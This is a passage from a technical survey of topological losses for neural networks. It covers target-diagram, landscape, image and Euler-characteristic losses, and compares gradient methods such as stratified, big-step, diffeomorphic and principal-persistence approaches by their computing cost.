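Negating a loss reverses its effect. Brüel-Gabrielsson and colleagues started from 100 random points in a square and obtained clusters, lines or holes by increasing some losses in the family and decreasing others. They describe $i_0=2$ in $H_1$ as promoting one hole, but the last row shows that this loss only allows a hole rather than promoting it, because it is zero whether the first loop is large, small or missing.

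The family was also tested on a regression model's 100 coefficients, treated as points on a line. When the true coefficients were all 1, 2 or 3, the standard penalties on large coefficients did no better than ordinary least squares, while $\mathcal E(1,0,2;\mathrm{PD}_0)$ and $\mathcal E(1,0,4;\mathrm{PD}_0)$ both did clearly better. The second of these allows for three clusters, which matches the true number of distinct values, so its success shows the benefit of correct prior knowledge.

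Multiplying all coordinates by $s$ multiplies a member of the family by $s^{p+q}$, so any member with $p+q \neq 0$ depends on the size of the point cloud as well as its shape.

### Strengthening a chosen feature

Heiter, Vandaele and colleagues (2023), in *Topologically Regularized Data Embeddings*, add an upper limit to the sum, which lets the designer single out one feature. To strengthen the $k$-th longest loop, the loss is

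$$L_{\text{topo}}=-(d_k-b_k).$$

One experiment compared three ways of strengthening the most persistent loop in a two-dimensional point drawing. Maximising the death value alone enlarged the loop but left gaps in its outline or opened new ones. Minimising the birth value alone closed the gaps without enlarging the loop. Maximising the difference between death and birth enlarged the loop and closed the gaps.

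The four points show why. If A and C each move 0.1 outwards along AC, the death rises from 5 to 5.2, but this also moves A away from D, so the birth rises from 4.5 to 4.580. If instead A and D each move 0.1 towards each other, the birth falls to 4.3, but the death also falls, to 4.920. Either way, the persistence grows only to 0.62, compared with 0.74 for a step that combines the two moves.

The ranking of features can change during training. When Heiter and colleagues maximised only the second most persistent loop in a random point cloud, they got two loops of equal size, because whenever the second loop outgrew the first, their ranks swapped and the optimiser switched to the other loop. In $H_0$, minimising only the second-largest finite death left a wide gap between two clusters, since the loss did not include the largest death.

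Homology itself also limits these losses. A point cloud shaped like an I and one shaped like a Y both have one component and no loops, so no loss based on their Betti numbers can distinguish them. Heiter and colleagues address this by computing the loss only on points far from the cloud's centre, which leaves two components for an I and three for a Y.

All these losses require someone to choose a target shape in advance. The alternative is to compute the target from other data, such as the network's inputs. Heiter and colleagues prefer prior knowledge because distances in high-dimensional data are often unstable. But prior knowledge can also be wrong, and a loss that rewards a loop will tend to produce one even if the data are not cyclic.

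### Matching a target diagram

A target-diagram loss measures how far the current diagram is from a chosen diagram $\beta$:

$$L_{\text{topo}}=\tfrac12 W_2(\mathrm{Dgm},\beta)^2,\qquad W_2(\mathrm{Dgm},\beta)^2=\min_\gamma\sum_x\lVert x-\gamma(x)\rVert^2.$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ pairs features with each other or with the diagonal, as the bottleneck distance does, but sums the squared distances of all pairs instead of taking the largest distance. Given the best pairing $\gamma^*$, the gradient at a feature $x$ is $x-\gamma^*(x)$, so gradient descent moves the feature towards its partner. Researchers use such losses for generative models of data with a characteristic shape, such as simulations of dark matter, and for dimension reduction, where the target comes from the inputs.

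Suppose the target for the four points is a single loop at $(4,5)$. Pairing it with the current loop at $(4.5,5)$ gives a loss of 0.25, while matching both to the diagonal gives 0.625. The loss therefore pairs the two loops, and minimising it lowers the birth to 4 and leaves the death at 5.

Now let the target be $(3.5,4)$, a loop with the same persistence as the current one but at a smaller scale. Pairing the two contributes 2 to the loss, whereas matching both to the diagonal contributes only 0.25. Minimising the loss therefore erases the existing loop. The loss is then 0.0625 and its gradient is zero, so training on this loss alone gets stuck with no loop.

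The switch between the two behaviours is abrupt, since a target of $(4.15,4.65)$ lowers the birth and a target of $(4.14,4.64)$ raises it. Carrière and colleagues warn about this instability and mention a remedy, entropic regularisation, which replaces the single best pairing with a blend of several. They also describe a singleton loss, $\lVert p_0-q_0\rVert$, which fixes the pairing by assigning one feature $p_0$ to one target $q_0$. This loss would not send the loop to the diagonal, but someone has to decide which feature to move.

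### One scale for all components

Some losses aim for even spacing. *Connectivity-Optimized Representation Learning via Persistent Homology* (2019) works with the list of $H_0$ deaths, and a loss of this kind is

$$L_{\text{topo}}=\sum_i|d_i-\eta|,$$

where $\eta$ is the desired scale. It discourages a cloud both from collapsing and from scattering. With $\eta=3.5$, its value on the four points is 1.459, and descent lengthens AB and CD while shortening BC.

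This loss is zero for four points at the corners of a square with sides of 3.5, and also for four points on a straight line with gaps of 3.5, so it controls the spacing of points but not their arrangement. It also depends on a scale, which has no natural value in a network whose activations can grow or shrink.

Persistent entropy does not require choosing a scale. It is the entropy of the fractions obtained by dividing each persistence by the total, so it is largest when all features are equally persistent. *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026), which concerns learned vectors placed before a language model's input, discusses maximising it to prevent a few features from dominating. The $H_0$ deaths of the four points have an entropy of 1.089, close to the maximum of $\ln 3\approx1.099$, and doubling all distances between the points would not change this.

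### Landscapes and images

The persistence landscape, which Bubenik (2012), in *Statistical topological data analysis using persistence landscapes*, introduced, turns a diagram into a sequence of functions that one can average and compare directly. Each feature becomes a tent over the scales at which it exists,

$$T_i(t)=\max\{0,\min(t-b_i,\,d_i-t)\},$$

and the $k$-th landscape function $\Lambda_k(t)$ is the $k$-th largest tent height at scale $t$. The loop of the four points gives a tent from 4.5 to 5 with a peak of 0.25.

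*The persistence landscape and some of its properties* (2018) explains that one can recover the diagram from the full sequence of landscape functions. In practice, programs keep only the first few functions and sample them at fixed scales. Kim, Zaheer and colleagues (2020), in *PLLay*, a network layer built on landscapes, argue that keeping the top functions automatically filters out noise. This is true only when taller tents cover the small ones, because a small feature at a scale where nothing else exists still appears in $\Lambda_1$. Sampling can also miss a feature completely. On a grid of whole numbers, the tent from 4.5 to 5 has height zero at every sample point.

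The gradient of a tent with respect to birth and death is piecewise constant. On the rising side, the height depends only on the birth, with derivative −1. On the falling side, it depends only on the death, with derivative 1. Outside the tent, both derivatives are zero. Landscapes are also stable, since the value of each landscape function at any scale changes by at most the bottleneck distance between the diagrams.

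A common loss is the squared difference between the current landscape and a target landscape, summed over all scales. It has the same weakness as the Wasserstein loss when the features are far apart. If the target is the tent of $(3.5,4)$, it doesn't overlap the current tent, and the only way to reduce the loss locally is to shrink the existing loop. If the target is an average of several landscapes, there may also be no cloud that brings the loss to zero, because a mean landscape does not have a corresponding diagram, as Bubenik notes.

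Persistence images, which Adams, Chepushtanova and colleagues (2015), in *Persistence Images*, introduced, replace each point of the diagram with a smooth bump. In the form that *Higher-Order Network Structure Inference* (2025) gives, the surface is

$$s(z)=\sum_i g(b_i,d_i)\,\varphi_i(z),$$

where $\varphi_i$ is typically a Gaussian centred on $(b_i,d_i)$ and $g$ is a weight, often the persistence. A program then samples the surface on a grid of pixels. The weight matters for continuity. As *PersLay* (2019) points out, summing over the points of a diagram is not continuous in general, and without a suitable weight a newly born feature of negligible persistence would add a full-sized bump.

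A persistence image records roughly where the features are and how persistent they are, but blurs together any that lie within a bump's width of each other. Its gradient is smooth as long as the pairing of simplices doesn't change. The width $\sigma$ determines how close a feature must be to a target for the target to affect its gradient. For example, suppose the loss is the squared difference between images weighted by persistence, with the target at $(4,5)$ and the current loop at $(4.5,5)$. With $\sigma=0.5$, the bumps overlap and descent enlarges the loop, as intended. With $\sigma=0.1$, they barely overlap and descent shrinks it. A wide bump therefore gives a more useful gradient early in training, but less precision later.

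### Euler characteristics

The Euler characteristic is the number of points minus the number of edges plus the number of triangles, and so on. It also equals the alternating sum of the Betti numbers:

$$\chi=\sum_k(-1)^k\,\#\{k\text{-simplices}\}=\beta_0-\beta_1+\beta_2-\cdots$$

Computing the Euler characteristic requires only counting simplices, without pairing births and deaths. Over the Vietoris–Rips filtration of the four points, it falls from 4 to 1 as the components merge, drops to 0 when the loop appears at 4.5, and returns to 1 when the loop fills in at 5. These values form the Euler characteristic curve. The curve doesn't identify individual features, and features of different dimensions can cancel, so one component without a loop and two components with one loop in total both have $\chi=1$.

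That cancellation weakens a loss in *HyperTopo-Adapters* (2026), a system for outlining diseased areas in pictures of leaves. The loss acts on the network's output, not its activations. It replaces the 0s and 1s of a pixel mask with probabilities, computes a soft Euler characteristic from products of neighbouring pixels, and penalises the squared difference from the correct value. Its stated aim is to close false holes and merge fragments, but a mask with one extra fragment and one extra hole still has the correct $\chi$. Two isolated pixels with probability 0.5 each also go unpenalised when the correct mask is a single patch, because their soft characteristic is $0.5+0.5=1$.

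The Euler characteristic $\chi$ is an integer, so it stays constant and then jumps, and it gives no useful gradient unless it is smoothed. Yusuf, Takahashi and Bhaduri (2026) add a squared difference in $\chi$ to a landscape loss in *PHINN*, a generator of artificial time series. They state that the combined loss has a gradient almost everywhere, but that would be true even if the $\chi$ term were unsmoothed and its gradient were zero.

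The Euler characteristic transform contains much more information. It sweeps a plane through a shape in many directions and records one curve for each. For a direction $\xi$, a simplex enters at the height $h_\xi(\sigma)$ of its highest vertex. Röell and Rieck (2023), in *Differentiable Euler Characteristic Transforms for Shape Classification*, replace each jump with a sigmoid, a smooth step $S$:

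$$\mathrm{ECT}(\xi,h)\approx\sum_k(-1)^k\sum_{\sigma\in K_k}S\big(\kappa(h-h_\xi(\sigma))\big).$$

Here $K_k$ is the set of $k$-simplices and $\kappa$ controls the sharpness. Increasing $\kappa$ makes the curve more accurate but concentrates its gradient near the jumps.

In *Encoding the Euler Characteristic Transform*, Blaser, Gardaa and colleagues (2026) avoid both the smoothing and the grid of heights by listing, for each direction, every vertex's height and the change in $\chi$ when the plane reaches it. The gradient comes only from the heights, which vary smoothly with the vertices' positions, because the changes in $\chi$ are integers. As input to a classifier, this version beat the grid version on all six datasets, by 1.5 to 9.5 percentage points when each used its best network. Blaser and colleagues did not test it as a loss.

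With enough directions, different shapes always have different transforms. *Topology meets Machine Learning* (2024) describes how the mean squared difference between two transforms can therefore serve as a loss that moves points towards a target shape. Röell and Rieck did this with two-dimensional point clouds, starting from random points.

For activation clouds, however, the name is misleading. Without edges or triangles, the transform only counts the points on one side of a plane. In the horizontal direction, the four points give a count of 2 at height 0 and 4 at height 3. Adding the figure's four sides changes these values to 1 and 0, which reflect the loop. On bare points, the loss matches the cloud's distribution along each direction, including its position and orientation, whereas a persistence diagram stays the same when the cloud is rotated. Matching these distributions may be useful,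 but it involves no connectivity.

### Optimising topology or selecting with it

Every loss so far that uses a persistence diagram depends on the cloud only through its births and deaths. Other losses use persistent homology to choose pairs of points, and then compare ordinary distances between those points:

$$L_{\text{sel}}=\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\big(\lVert z_u-z_v\rVert-r_{uv}\big)^2.$$

The set $E$ might contain the edges of a minimum spanning tree, and $r_{uv}$ might be the distance between $u$ and $v$ in another space, such as the input space. Topological autoencoders use a loss of this type. Papers often call both types "topological losses", and their gradients can look alike because both act on a few selected edges.

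Relabelling the points separates them. Suppose the original four points supply $E$ and the reference distances, and the activations of B and D then change places. The cloud as a set is the same, so its diagram is unchanged and any loss computed from it keeps its value. The selected edges, however, now have the wrong lengths: AB is 4.5 instead of 3, BC 3.041 instead of 4, and CD 4 instead of 3.041. $L_{\text{sel}}$ rises from 0 to 4.09. It constrains which inputs are near each other, which the diagram of a single cloud cannot do. (Representation Topology Divergence fails this test although it does optimise births and deaths, because it builds its diagram from two clouds whose points correspond.)

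Conversely, $L_{\text{sel}}$ can be zero when the topology is wrong. If AB, BC and CD keep their original lengths but the chain folds into a triangle so that D lands on A, the $H_0$ deaths become 0, 3 and 3.041 instead of 3, 3.041 and 4. The loss does not prevent this if a program selects $E$ only once, from the inputs. If the program also selected edges from the current activations, and repeated the selection during training, the loss would include the new edge DA.

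*Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* moves further from the diagram by approximating each point's $H_0$ death with a smoothed, differentiable distance to its nearest neighbour. Without the smoothing, these distances for the four points are 3, 3, 3.041 and 3.041, so the death at 4, where the two pairs merge, is missing. Moving the pairs further apart would raise that death without changing any nearest-neighbour distance, so the approximation captures local spacing but can miss the separation between clusters.

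The best way to tell which kind of loss a paper uses is to look at what the formula subtracts. Differences between births, deaths or summaries of them indicate that training optimises topology, whereas differences between distances for named pairs indicate that topology only selects the pairs. In the second case, a useful experiment is to replace the selected pairs with the same number of random or nearest-neighbour pairs. If the results stay the same, the benefit came from preserving distances, and persistent homology contributed nothing.

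## Gradient methods and computing cost

Whichever loss the designer chooses, the program has to measure the activation cloud again at every training step, because each step moves the points. The amount of computation this takes depends mainly on the number of points and on whether the loss involves loops.

### Counting the simplices

A cloud of $n$ points has $n(n-1)/2$ edges and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triangles.

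| Points | Edges | Triangles |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 496 | 4,960 |
| 256 | 32,640 | 2,763,520 |
| 512 | 130,816 | 22,238,720 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

A loss on $H_0$ needs only the minimum spanning tree, which a program can build from the distance matrix of $n$ points in time proportional to $n^2$. For 1,000 points, that is about half a million distances, which takes little computation by the standards of neural network training.

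Finding loops requires the triangles, and the standard algorithm gives each triangle a column that lists its edges in order of length. It then adds earlier columns to later ones, cancelling repeated edges, until no two columns have the same longest edge. In the four-point example, adding the column of ABC to that of ACD cancels AC and leaves DA as the longest edge, so the algorithm pairs ACD with DA. In the worst case, the running time grows with the cube of the number of simplices, which is about $5\times10^{24}$ operations for 1,000 points.

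Wong, Lee and Yan (2025) point out in *Towards Scalable Topological Regularizers* that real data rarely come close to this bound. Good software also avoids much of the work. Ripser, a widely used program for Vietoris–Rips diagrams, generates triangles when it needs them instead of storing the whole matrix, and skips columns whose outcome it can predict. GPU-assisted programs run some of the work in parallel on the graphics processor and leave the rest to the CPU, because the column additions depend on one another. None of this changes the worst case, and the 2026 survey by Carrière and colleagues still describes computing Vietoris–Rips diagrams with loops as prohibitive for clouds of a few thousand points.

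Wong and colleagues timed a loss on the full $H_0$ and $H_1$ diagrams of points in the plane, using a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. A hundred gradient steps took 2.0 seconds with 256 points, 10.4 seconds with 512, and 656 seconds with the largest point cloud they tried. They call this growth exponential, but the worst-case bound on running time is a power of the number of points. Going from 256 to 512 points multiplied the number of triangles by about eight and the running time by about five.

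### Sparse gradients and too many solutions

The gradients are slow to compute and also sparse. A loss on a single loop moves at most four activations out of several hundred.

Corcoran and Deng (2020), in *Regularization of Persistent Homology Gradient Computation*, connect this to a more basic problem. Moving a cloud towards a desired diagram is an ill-posed inverse problem, since infinitely many clouds have the same diagram and the loss does not favour any of them. They illustrated this with 100 points in two compact clusters and a loss equal to the squared persistence of the component that dies when the clusters merge. Plain gradient descent reduced the loss by moving individual points across the gap and left most of each cluster where it was, although the obvious way to reduce it is to bring the clusters together.

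Their remedy is a grouping term, which penalises changes in the distances between points that started close together:

$$\tau(X)=\sum_{\lVert x'_i-x'_j\rVert\le s}\big(\lVert x'_i-x'_j\rVert-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\big)^2 .$$

Here $x'_i$ is the starting position of point $i$, $x_i$ is its current position, and $s$ is the radius of a neighbourhood. With this term, each of the two clusters moved as a whole, as did each end of a 300-point horseshoe in a second example. Using the term assumes that the starting arrangement is worth keeping, which is reasonable for finished data but doubtful for the activations of a network early in training.

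A network's shared weights already spread the gradient to other points, but this can do harm. In *Topological regularization via persistence-sensitive optimization*, Nigmetov, Krishnapriyan and colleagues (2024) trained a five-layer network and then took 30 steps on a loss that penalised only the small features of its output function. The gradient acted on a few critical inputs, and the weights carried the change to all the others. The optimiser flattened the whole function towards a constant, which removed the large features along with the small ones. Adding a reward for large features either had no effect or made the function explode numerically.

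### Persistence-sensitive optimisation

Nigmetov and colleagues propose working out in advance what the simplified function should look like, then training the network towards it at every point. Their filtration comes from the network's output, not from distances between activations. They connect each training input to its nearest neighbours to form a graph, and add the inputs in order of the network's output value. A component is born at a local minimum and dies when it joins a component with a lower minimum.

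Suppose that six inputs in a row have the outputs 0, 3, 2.3, 2.2, 2.4 and 5. The valley around 2.2 is a component with birth 2.2 and death 3, so its persistence is 0.8. A loss on the diagram raises the 2.2 and lowers the 3. Once the 2.2 has passed 2.3, its neighbour becomes the minimum, and the optimiser has to start moving that one too. Persistence-sensitive optimisation goes through the following steps instead:

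1. Choose a threshold $\varepsilon$, here 1, below which a feature counts as noise.
2. Build the merge tree, a record of which components join and at what value.
3. Raise every input in a noisy valley to the value at which the valley joins a persistent one. The target function $g$ is then 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 5.
4. Hold $g$ fixed and take five to ten gradient steps on $\tfrac12\lVert f_\theta-g\rVert^2$, where $f_\theta$ is the network's output.

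For connected components, there is always a target function within $\varepsilon$ of the original that keeps exactly the features with persistence above $\varepsilon$. Matching this target would be a smooth, convex problem if the optimiser could change the output values directly. The problem is not convex when the variables are network weights, but every input in a noisy valley still contributes to the gradient.

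The method computes one merge tree per phase, whereas a diagram loss needs a new one at every step. On ten small datasets, computing the loss was 8 to 11 times faster than with a diagram loss, and the whole phase, including backpropagation, was 1.4 to 2.6 times faster. The paper's text gives a range of 2 to 20 times, which its own timings do not support. The method handles only components of a function on a graph. It does not apply directly to the Vietoris–Rips filtration of an activation cloud, where every component is born at 0 and there are no valleys to fill.

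### Gradients from neighbouring strata

In the four-point example, the third gradient step lowered the persistence because, during the step, a different diagonal became the shorter one and a different side became the longest. The optimiser was close to the boundaries of its stratum but used only the gradient inside it. *A Gradient Sampling Algorithm for Stratified Maps* (Leygonie, Carrière and colleagues, 2021) also uses gradients from the other side of such boundaries.

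Stratified gradient sampling extends an older technique, gradient sampling, which computes the gradient at random points within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the current position and moves along the shortest weighted average of these gradients. Even if the gradients point in very different directions, this average still lowers the loss in all the sampled regions. Gradient sampling needs more samples than there are coordinates. For 250 activations in a layer of width 4,096, there are over a million coordinates, so each step requires computing over a million diagrams. Stratified gradient sampling needs only one sample for each stratum within $\varepsilon$.

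After two plain steps, the four points have diagonals AC = 5.241 and BD = 5.244, and long sides DA = 4.261 and BC = 4.161. Four strata lie within distance $\varepsilon=0.06$ of these points, one for each choice of shorter diagonal and longest side. The shortest weighted average of their gradients weights them almost equally, so moving along it lengthens both diagonals and shortens both long sides. A step of 0.1 times this vector raises the persistence from 0.980 to 1.019, whereas the plain step lowered it to 0.922.

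The convergence theorem for plain descent gives no rate. For stratified descent, Leygonie and colleagues prove one. With suitable step sizes, the algorithm needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\eta\,\min(\varepsilon,\eta)}$$

steps to reach a position where some weighted average of the gradients within distance $\varepsilon$ has length at most $\eta$. Such a position is approximately critical. The price is the search for nearby strata, a plain gradient in each of them, and a small optimisation problem to find the shortest average. Leygonie and colleagues search by swapping neighbouring values in the filtration order, and they demonstrate this for functions on the vertices of a fixed complex. Vietoris–Rips filtrations are harder, because the program must also find a cloud whose distances have the new order.

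### Big steps

In *Topological Optimization with Big Steps*, Nigmetov and Morozov (2022) use information that the reduction algorithm already computes but other methods discard. They start with a singleton loss, which moves one feature of the diagram to a target. Other simplices may take over the pairing as the feature moves, so they find all the simplices that would do so, called the critical set, and move them together.

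Suppose the goal is to raise the death of the four-point loop from 5 to 5.5. Triangle ACD currently ends the loop. If only AC grows, ACD enters the filtration later, and once its value passes 5.408, triangle BCD ends the loop instead. The critical set is therefore ACD and BCD, whose longest edges are AC and BD. The big-step gradient lengthens both diagonals, so it moves all four points, while the plain gradient of the death moves only A and C.

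The program can read the critical set from its record of column additions. When it reduced the column of BCD, it added the column of ACD, which shows that BCD can replace ACD. Nigmetov and Morozov prove that for a singleton loss this lookup gives the exact critical set, in time proportional to the number of simplices it examines. When $k$ simplices have equal values, an exact gradient generally requires checking all $k!$ orders, but for a singleton loss one order is enough.

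This exactness applies to the entry scales of simplices, which the proof treats as freely adjustable. In a Vietoris–Rips filtration, these scales are distances between points and cannot all change independently, because 101 points in the plane have 5,050 distances but only 202 coordinates. When a loss involves several features, different features may also require different targets for the same simplex. Nigmetov and Morozov then choose the target furthest from the current value, a heuristic without a guarantee. In their experiments, the method needed about a tenth as many steps as plain gradient descent.

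### Subsamples

For large point clouds, computing even one persistence diagram per step takes too much computation, so a natural alternative is to compute it on a random subset. The stability theorem supports this for measurement but not for gradients, because two functions can have nearly equal values everywhere and very different slopes.

For example, if we keep 50 of 2,000 random points on a circle of radius 1, the loop dies at roughly $\sqrt3$ in both clouds, the side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits in the circle. Such a triangle can have any orientation, so the critical edge in the subset is usually in a different place. A given edge of the full cloud has only about a 1 in 1,600 chance of being in the subset.

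The birth gradient is worse. A loop is born when the largest gap between neighbouring points closes. In the subset, this gap covers 9% of the circumference on average, and about 180 points of the full cloud lie inside it. A loss that rewards the loop therefore pulls together the two sides of a gap that exists only in the subset.

Averaging the gradients of many subsets gives what the survey by Carrière and colleagues calls a distributed gradient. It acts on more points and takes much less computation than the gradient of a full diagram. 100 subsets of 50 points have 1.96 million triangles in total, compared with 1.33 billion for all 2,000 points. As with training on batches, this method lowers the average loss of a subset, so averaging over more subsets will not recover a feature that the subsets are too small to show.

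### Diffeomorphic gradients

Carrière, Theveneau and Lacombe (2024), in *Diffeomorphic interpolation for efficient persistence-based topological optimization*, extend a sparse gradient to the whole space. Let $I$ be the set of points with a non-zero gradient, and let $a_i$ be the gradient at point $x_i$. They construct the vector field

$$\tilde v(x)=\sum_{i\in I}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\alpha_i ,$$

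and choose the vectors $\alpha_i$ so that $\tilde v(x_i)=a_i$ for every $i$ in $I$. Points near a critical point move in almost the same way as that point, and points much further away than $\sigma$ hardly move. Finding the $\alpha_i$ means solving a linear system with one row per critical point, which takes little time because there are so few of them.

If the points follow this field continuously, the loss falls at the rate $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$, exactly as it does under the plain gradient, because only moving the points in $I$ changes the loss immediately, and the two fields agree on those points. Moving the extra points helps in later steps, because a neighbour that would otherwise have become critical and slowed the descent has already moved.

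The field is defined everywhere, so a gradient computed on a subset can move the full point cloud. A program can also record the sequence of fields and apply it to new data, or run it backwards. This smooth, reversible deformation can widen or round a loop, but it cannot turn an open curve into a closed one. Carrière and colleagues encountered this limit in 2024 with two-dimensional codes of images of rotating objects. Codes that started with no loop or two loops did not become a single clean loop.

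They also bound how abruptly the field can change from point to point. Apart from a slowly growing factor, each additional dimension multiplies the bound by about $2.5\sigma$, so for any $\sigma$ above 0.4 it is too large to be useful in a layer with hundreds of units. Their main experiments were in two and three dimensions. In a wide layer, the distances between points are often similar, and a kernel of fixed width may then reach nearly every point or nearly none.

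### The methods side by side

The survey by Carrière and colleagues ran these methods on the same problems, except for persistence-sensitive optimisation. For the first test, they placed 100 points near a unit circle and an outlier near its centre, and rewarded persistent loops, with a penalty to keep the points within a square. Each method took 20 steps, with the best of 12 learning-rate schedules. In the second test, an autoencoder compressed two nested circles from nine dimensions to two, with a loss on the distance between the $H_1$ diagrams before and after compression. (An autoencoder is a network that encodes its input as a short vector and reconstructs the input from it.)

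| Method | Circle, 20 steps | Autoencoder, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.55 s | 3.39 s |
| Stratified | 4.55 s | 4.54 s |
| Big-step | 62.1 s | 776.5 s |
| Continuation | 0.60 s | 1.25 s |
| Diffeomorphic | 0.64 s | 1.89 s |

On the circle, the big-step method lowered the loss clearly more than the other methods and came close to the best possible arrangement in fewer than ten steps. But this comparison counts steps, and plain descent could have taken more than 2,000 of them in the 62 seconds that the big-step method needed. The 2024 paper on diffeomorphic gradients compared running times, using a loss that shrinks a loop of 200 points. Both the big-step and the diffeomorphic method needed far fewer steps than plain descent, and the diffeomorphic method took significantly less time than either of the others.

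On the autoencoder, the diffeomorphic and big-step methods reached the lowest topological loss. The others barely improved on the starting point, which was already fairly good because ordinary training had preserved much of the shape. The stratified method did not do noticeably better than plain descent in either test. Carrière and colleagues regard its value as mainly theoretical, since it provides a guarantee that is unnecessary for easy problems.

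A third test used the Stanford bunny, a standard three-dimensional scan with 35,947 points, and rewarded the persistence of its cavity. Computing this persistence requires tetrahedra, and the full cloud has about $7\times10^{16}$ of them, so each step used a random subset of 100 points. Plain descent moved about four points per step. After 200 steps it had moved at most about 2% of the cloud, with no visible change. Averaging the gradients from ten subsets moved about 40 points per step, which was still too few to matter. The diffeomorphic gradient moved the whole surface and enlarged the cavity. Applying the diffeomorphic extension to the average of ten gradients lowered the loss most per step, but the single-subset version was faster overall, according to the survey.

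The survey is inconsistent about relative running times in this test. In a footnote, a diffeomorphic step and ten averaged gradients take similar times, but in the main text the ten gradients take about ten times as long as the diffeomorphic step. The footnote is more plausible, because Carrière and colleagues found in 2024 that a diffeomorphic step on the same point cloud took about ten times as long as a plain one.

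### Principal persistence measures

Wong and colleagues take subsampling to its limit. They use the smallest subsets that can have a feature at all, which makes the reduction algorithm unnecessary. A feature of dimension $q$ needs at least $2q+2$ points, so a loop needs four. With exactly that many points there is at most one feature, and a short formula gives its birth and death. For each point $x$ in the subset $S$, let $d_1(x)$ be its largest distance to another point and $d_2(x)$ its second largest. Then

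$$t_b=\max_{x\in S} d_2(x),\qquad t_d=\min_{x\in S} d_1(x),$$

and $S$ has a feature if $t_d>t_b$. In the four-point example, the largest distances from A, B, C and D are 5, 5.408, 5 and 5.408, and the second largest are 4.5, 4, 4 and 4.5. The formula gives a birth of 4.5 and a death of 5, the same values as the full algorithm.

The principal persistence measure of a point cloud is the distribution of these features over all subsets of the right size, including those with no feature. The concept comes from earlier work by Gómez and Mémoli. In practice, a program draws 1,024 or 2,048 random subsets and applies the formula to them in parallel on the graphics processor.

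A regulariser then has to compare two such distributions, for example those of real and generated images. Wong and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity within each distribution with the average similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(z,z')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(z,w)+\mathbb E\,k(w,w').$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are independent draws from one distribution, and $w$ and $w'$ from the other. Write a feature as $z=(b,\ell)$, with birth $b$ and persistence $\ell$. The similarity is

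$$k(z,w)=\ell_z\,\ell_w\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-w\rVert^2}{2\sigma}\right),$$

so features of low persistence count for little and subsets without a feature contribute nothing. The regulariser is a weighted sum of the discrepancies for $q=0$ and $q=1$.

Wong and colleagues prove that its gradient is continuous when the data and the random inputs have smooth densities and the networks are continuously differentiable. The exception is where the two distributions coincide, because a norm is not differentiable at zero. Critical edges still switch within individual subsets, but each switch has negligible weight in an average over infinitely many subsets. Training uses finitely many subsets, and networks with ReLU units are not continuously differentiable. The theorem therefore explains why the gradient should be steadier than that of a full diagram, but does not guarantee this for a real training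 run.

Principal persistence measures describe the geometry of small groups of points, which depends on much more than the holes in the cloud, so they are not purely topological. For $q=0$, the subsets are pairs, and the measure is the distribution of all pairwise distances. Four points have six pairwise distances, but only three are $H_0$ deaths. For $q=1$, any four points near the corners of a square count as a loop, even inside a filled disc, where the full diagram has no prominent loop.

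In the task that Wong and colleagues used to time full diagrams, 100 steps with 1,024 subsets took 0.61 seconds for both 256 and 512 points. Doubling the number of subsets raised this to about one second. When they replaced the discrepancy with a Wasserstein distance, 1,024 subsets took 14 to 16 seconds, so a large part of the speedup comes from the discrepancy being faster to compute.

In the first experiment, 512 points in the plane had to match a circle or a pair of intersecting circles. Adding the regulariser to a standard distance between distributions brought the full $H_1$ diagram much closer to the target. The distance to the target spiked at first, while the cloud passed through arrangements without a clear loop. The result is useful evidence because the evaluation used the full diagram rather than the quantity that training had optimised.

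The larger experiments used generative adversarial networks. A generator produces images from random numbers, and a discriminator maps real and generated images to vectors, which are compared during training. The regulariser acted on batches of 192 discriminator outputs, each with 128 units for image generation or 64 for classification. For images of 32 × 32 pixels, a measure of the distance between generated and real images (lower is better) fell from 0.73 to 0.56 on drawings of anime faces and from 0.72 to 0.58 on photographs of celebrities.

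These are the best results from nine combinations of weight and kernel width. On the anime faces, only four combinations improved on the unregularised score of 0.73, and four were worse. On the celebrity faces, six improved on 0.72 and two were worse. The gain in image quality therefore depends heavily on tuning. Choosing the best of nine runs by the reported score also exaggerates the gain.

The classification results are stronger. Wong and colleagues trained the adversarial network without labels, froze the discriminator, and trained a small classifier on its output using only a few labelled images. Their baseline was a classifier trained on the labelled images alone. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

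| Dataset (labels) | Baseline | Without regulariser | With regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (200) | 67.2 | 62.7 | 76.8 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (200) | 48.4 | 47.8 | 75.8 |
| MNIST (200) | 80.5 | 71.1 | 96.6 |
| SVHN (400) | 44.7 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

The first three datasets contain small greyscale images of clothing, Japanese characters and digits, while SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers. On the greyscale datasets, the gains were far larger than the differences between settings, so tuning does not explain them. It is less clear whether topology does, because Wong and colleagues varied the overall weight and the kernel width but did not test the pairwise-distance part on its own. A regulariser that only matches the distribution of distances might produce much of the same improvement.

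### Feasible batches and layers

Current software is fast enough to compute a minimum spanning tree at every step for batches of several thousand activations. Full diagrams with loops are practical for a few hundred. The timings by Wong and colleagues come to about 0.02 seconds per step for 256 points and 0.1 seconds for 512. They used batches of 192, a size at which principal persistence measures are only about three times faster than full diagrams, so the steadier gradient is a better reason than speed to use these measures. For thousands of points, a loop loss needs subsampling.

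These times are for points in the plane. Activation clouds in wide layers may take longer, because high-dimensional clouds tend to have many more short-lived loops and each regularised layer needs its own diagram. If training splits a batch across several processors, the processors have to exchange activations before any of them can compute the distances for the whole batch.

The width of the layer adds little to the computation because it affects only the distances between activations. For 512 activations of width 4,096, computing these distances takes about 540 million multiplications, a small task for a graphics processor. However, evidence that the gradients are useful at such widths is lacking. The experiments that compared gradient methods optimised points in two or three dimensions, and the widest layer to which Wong and colleagues applied their regulariser had 128 units.

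## Preserving topology in autoencoders and embeddings

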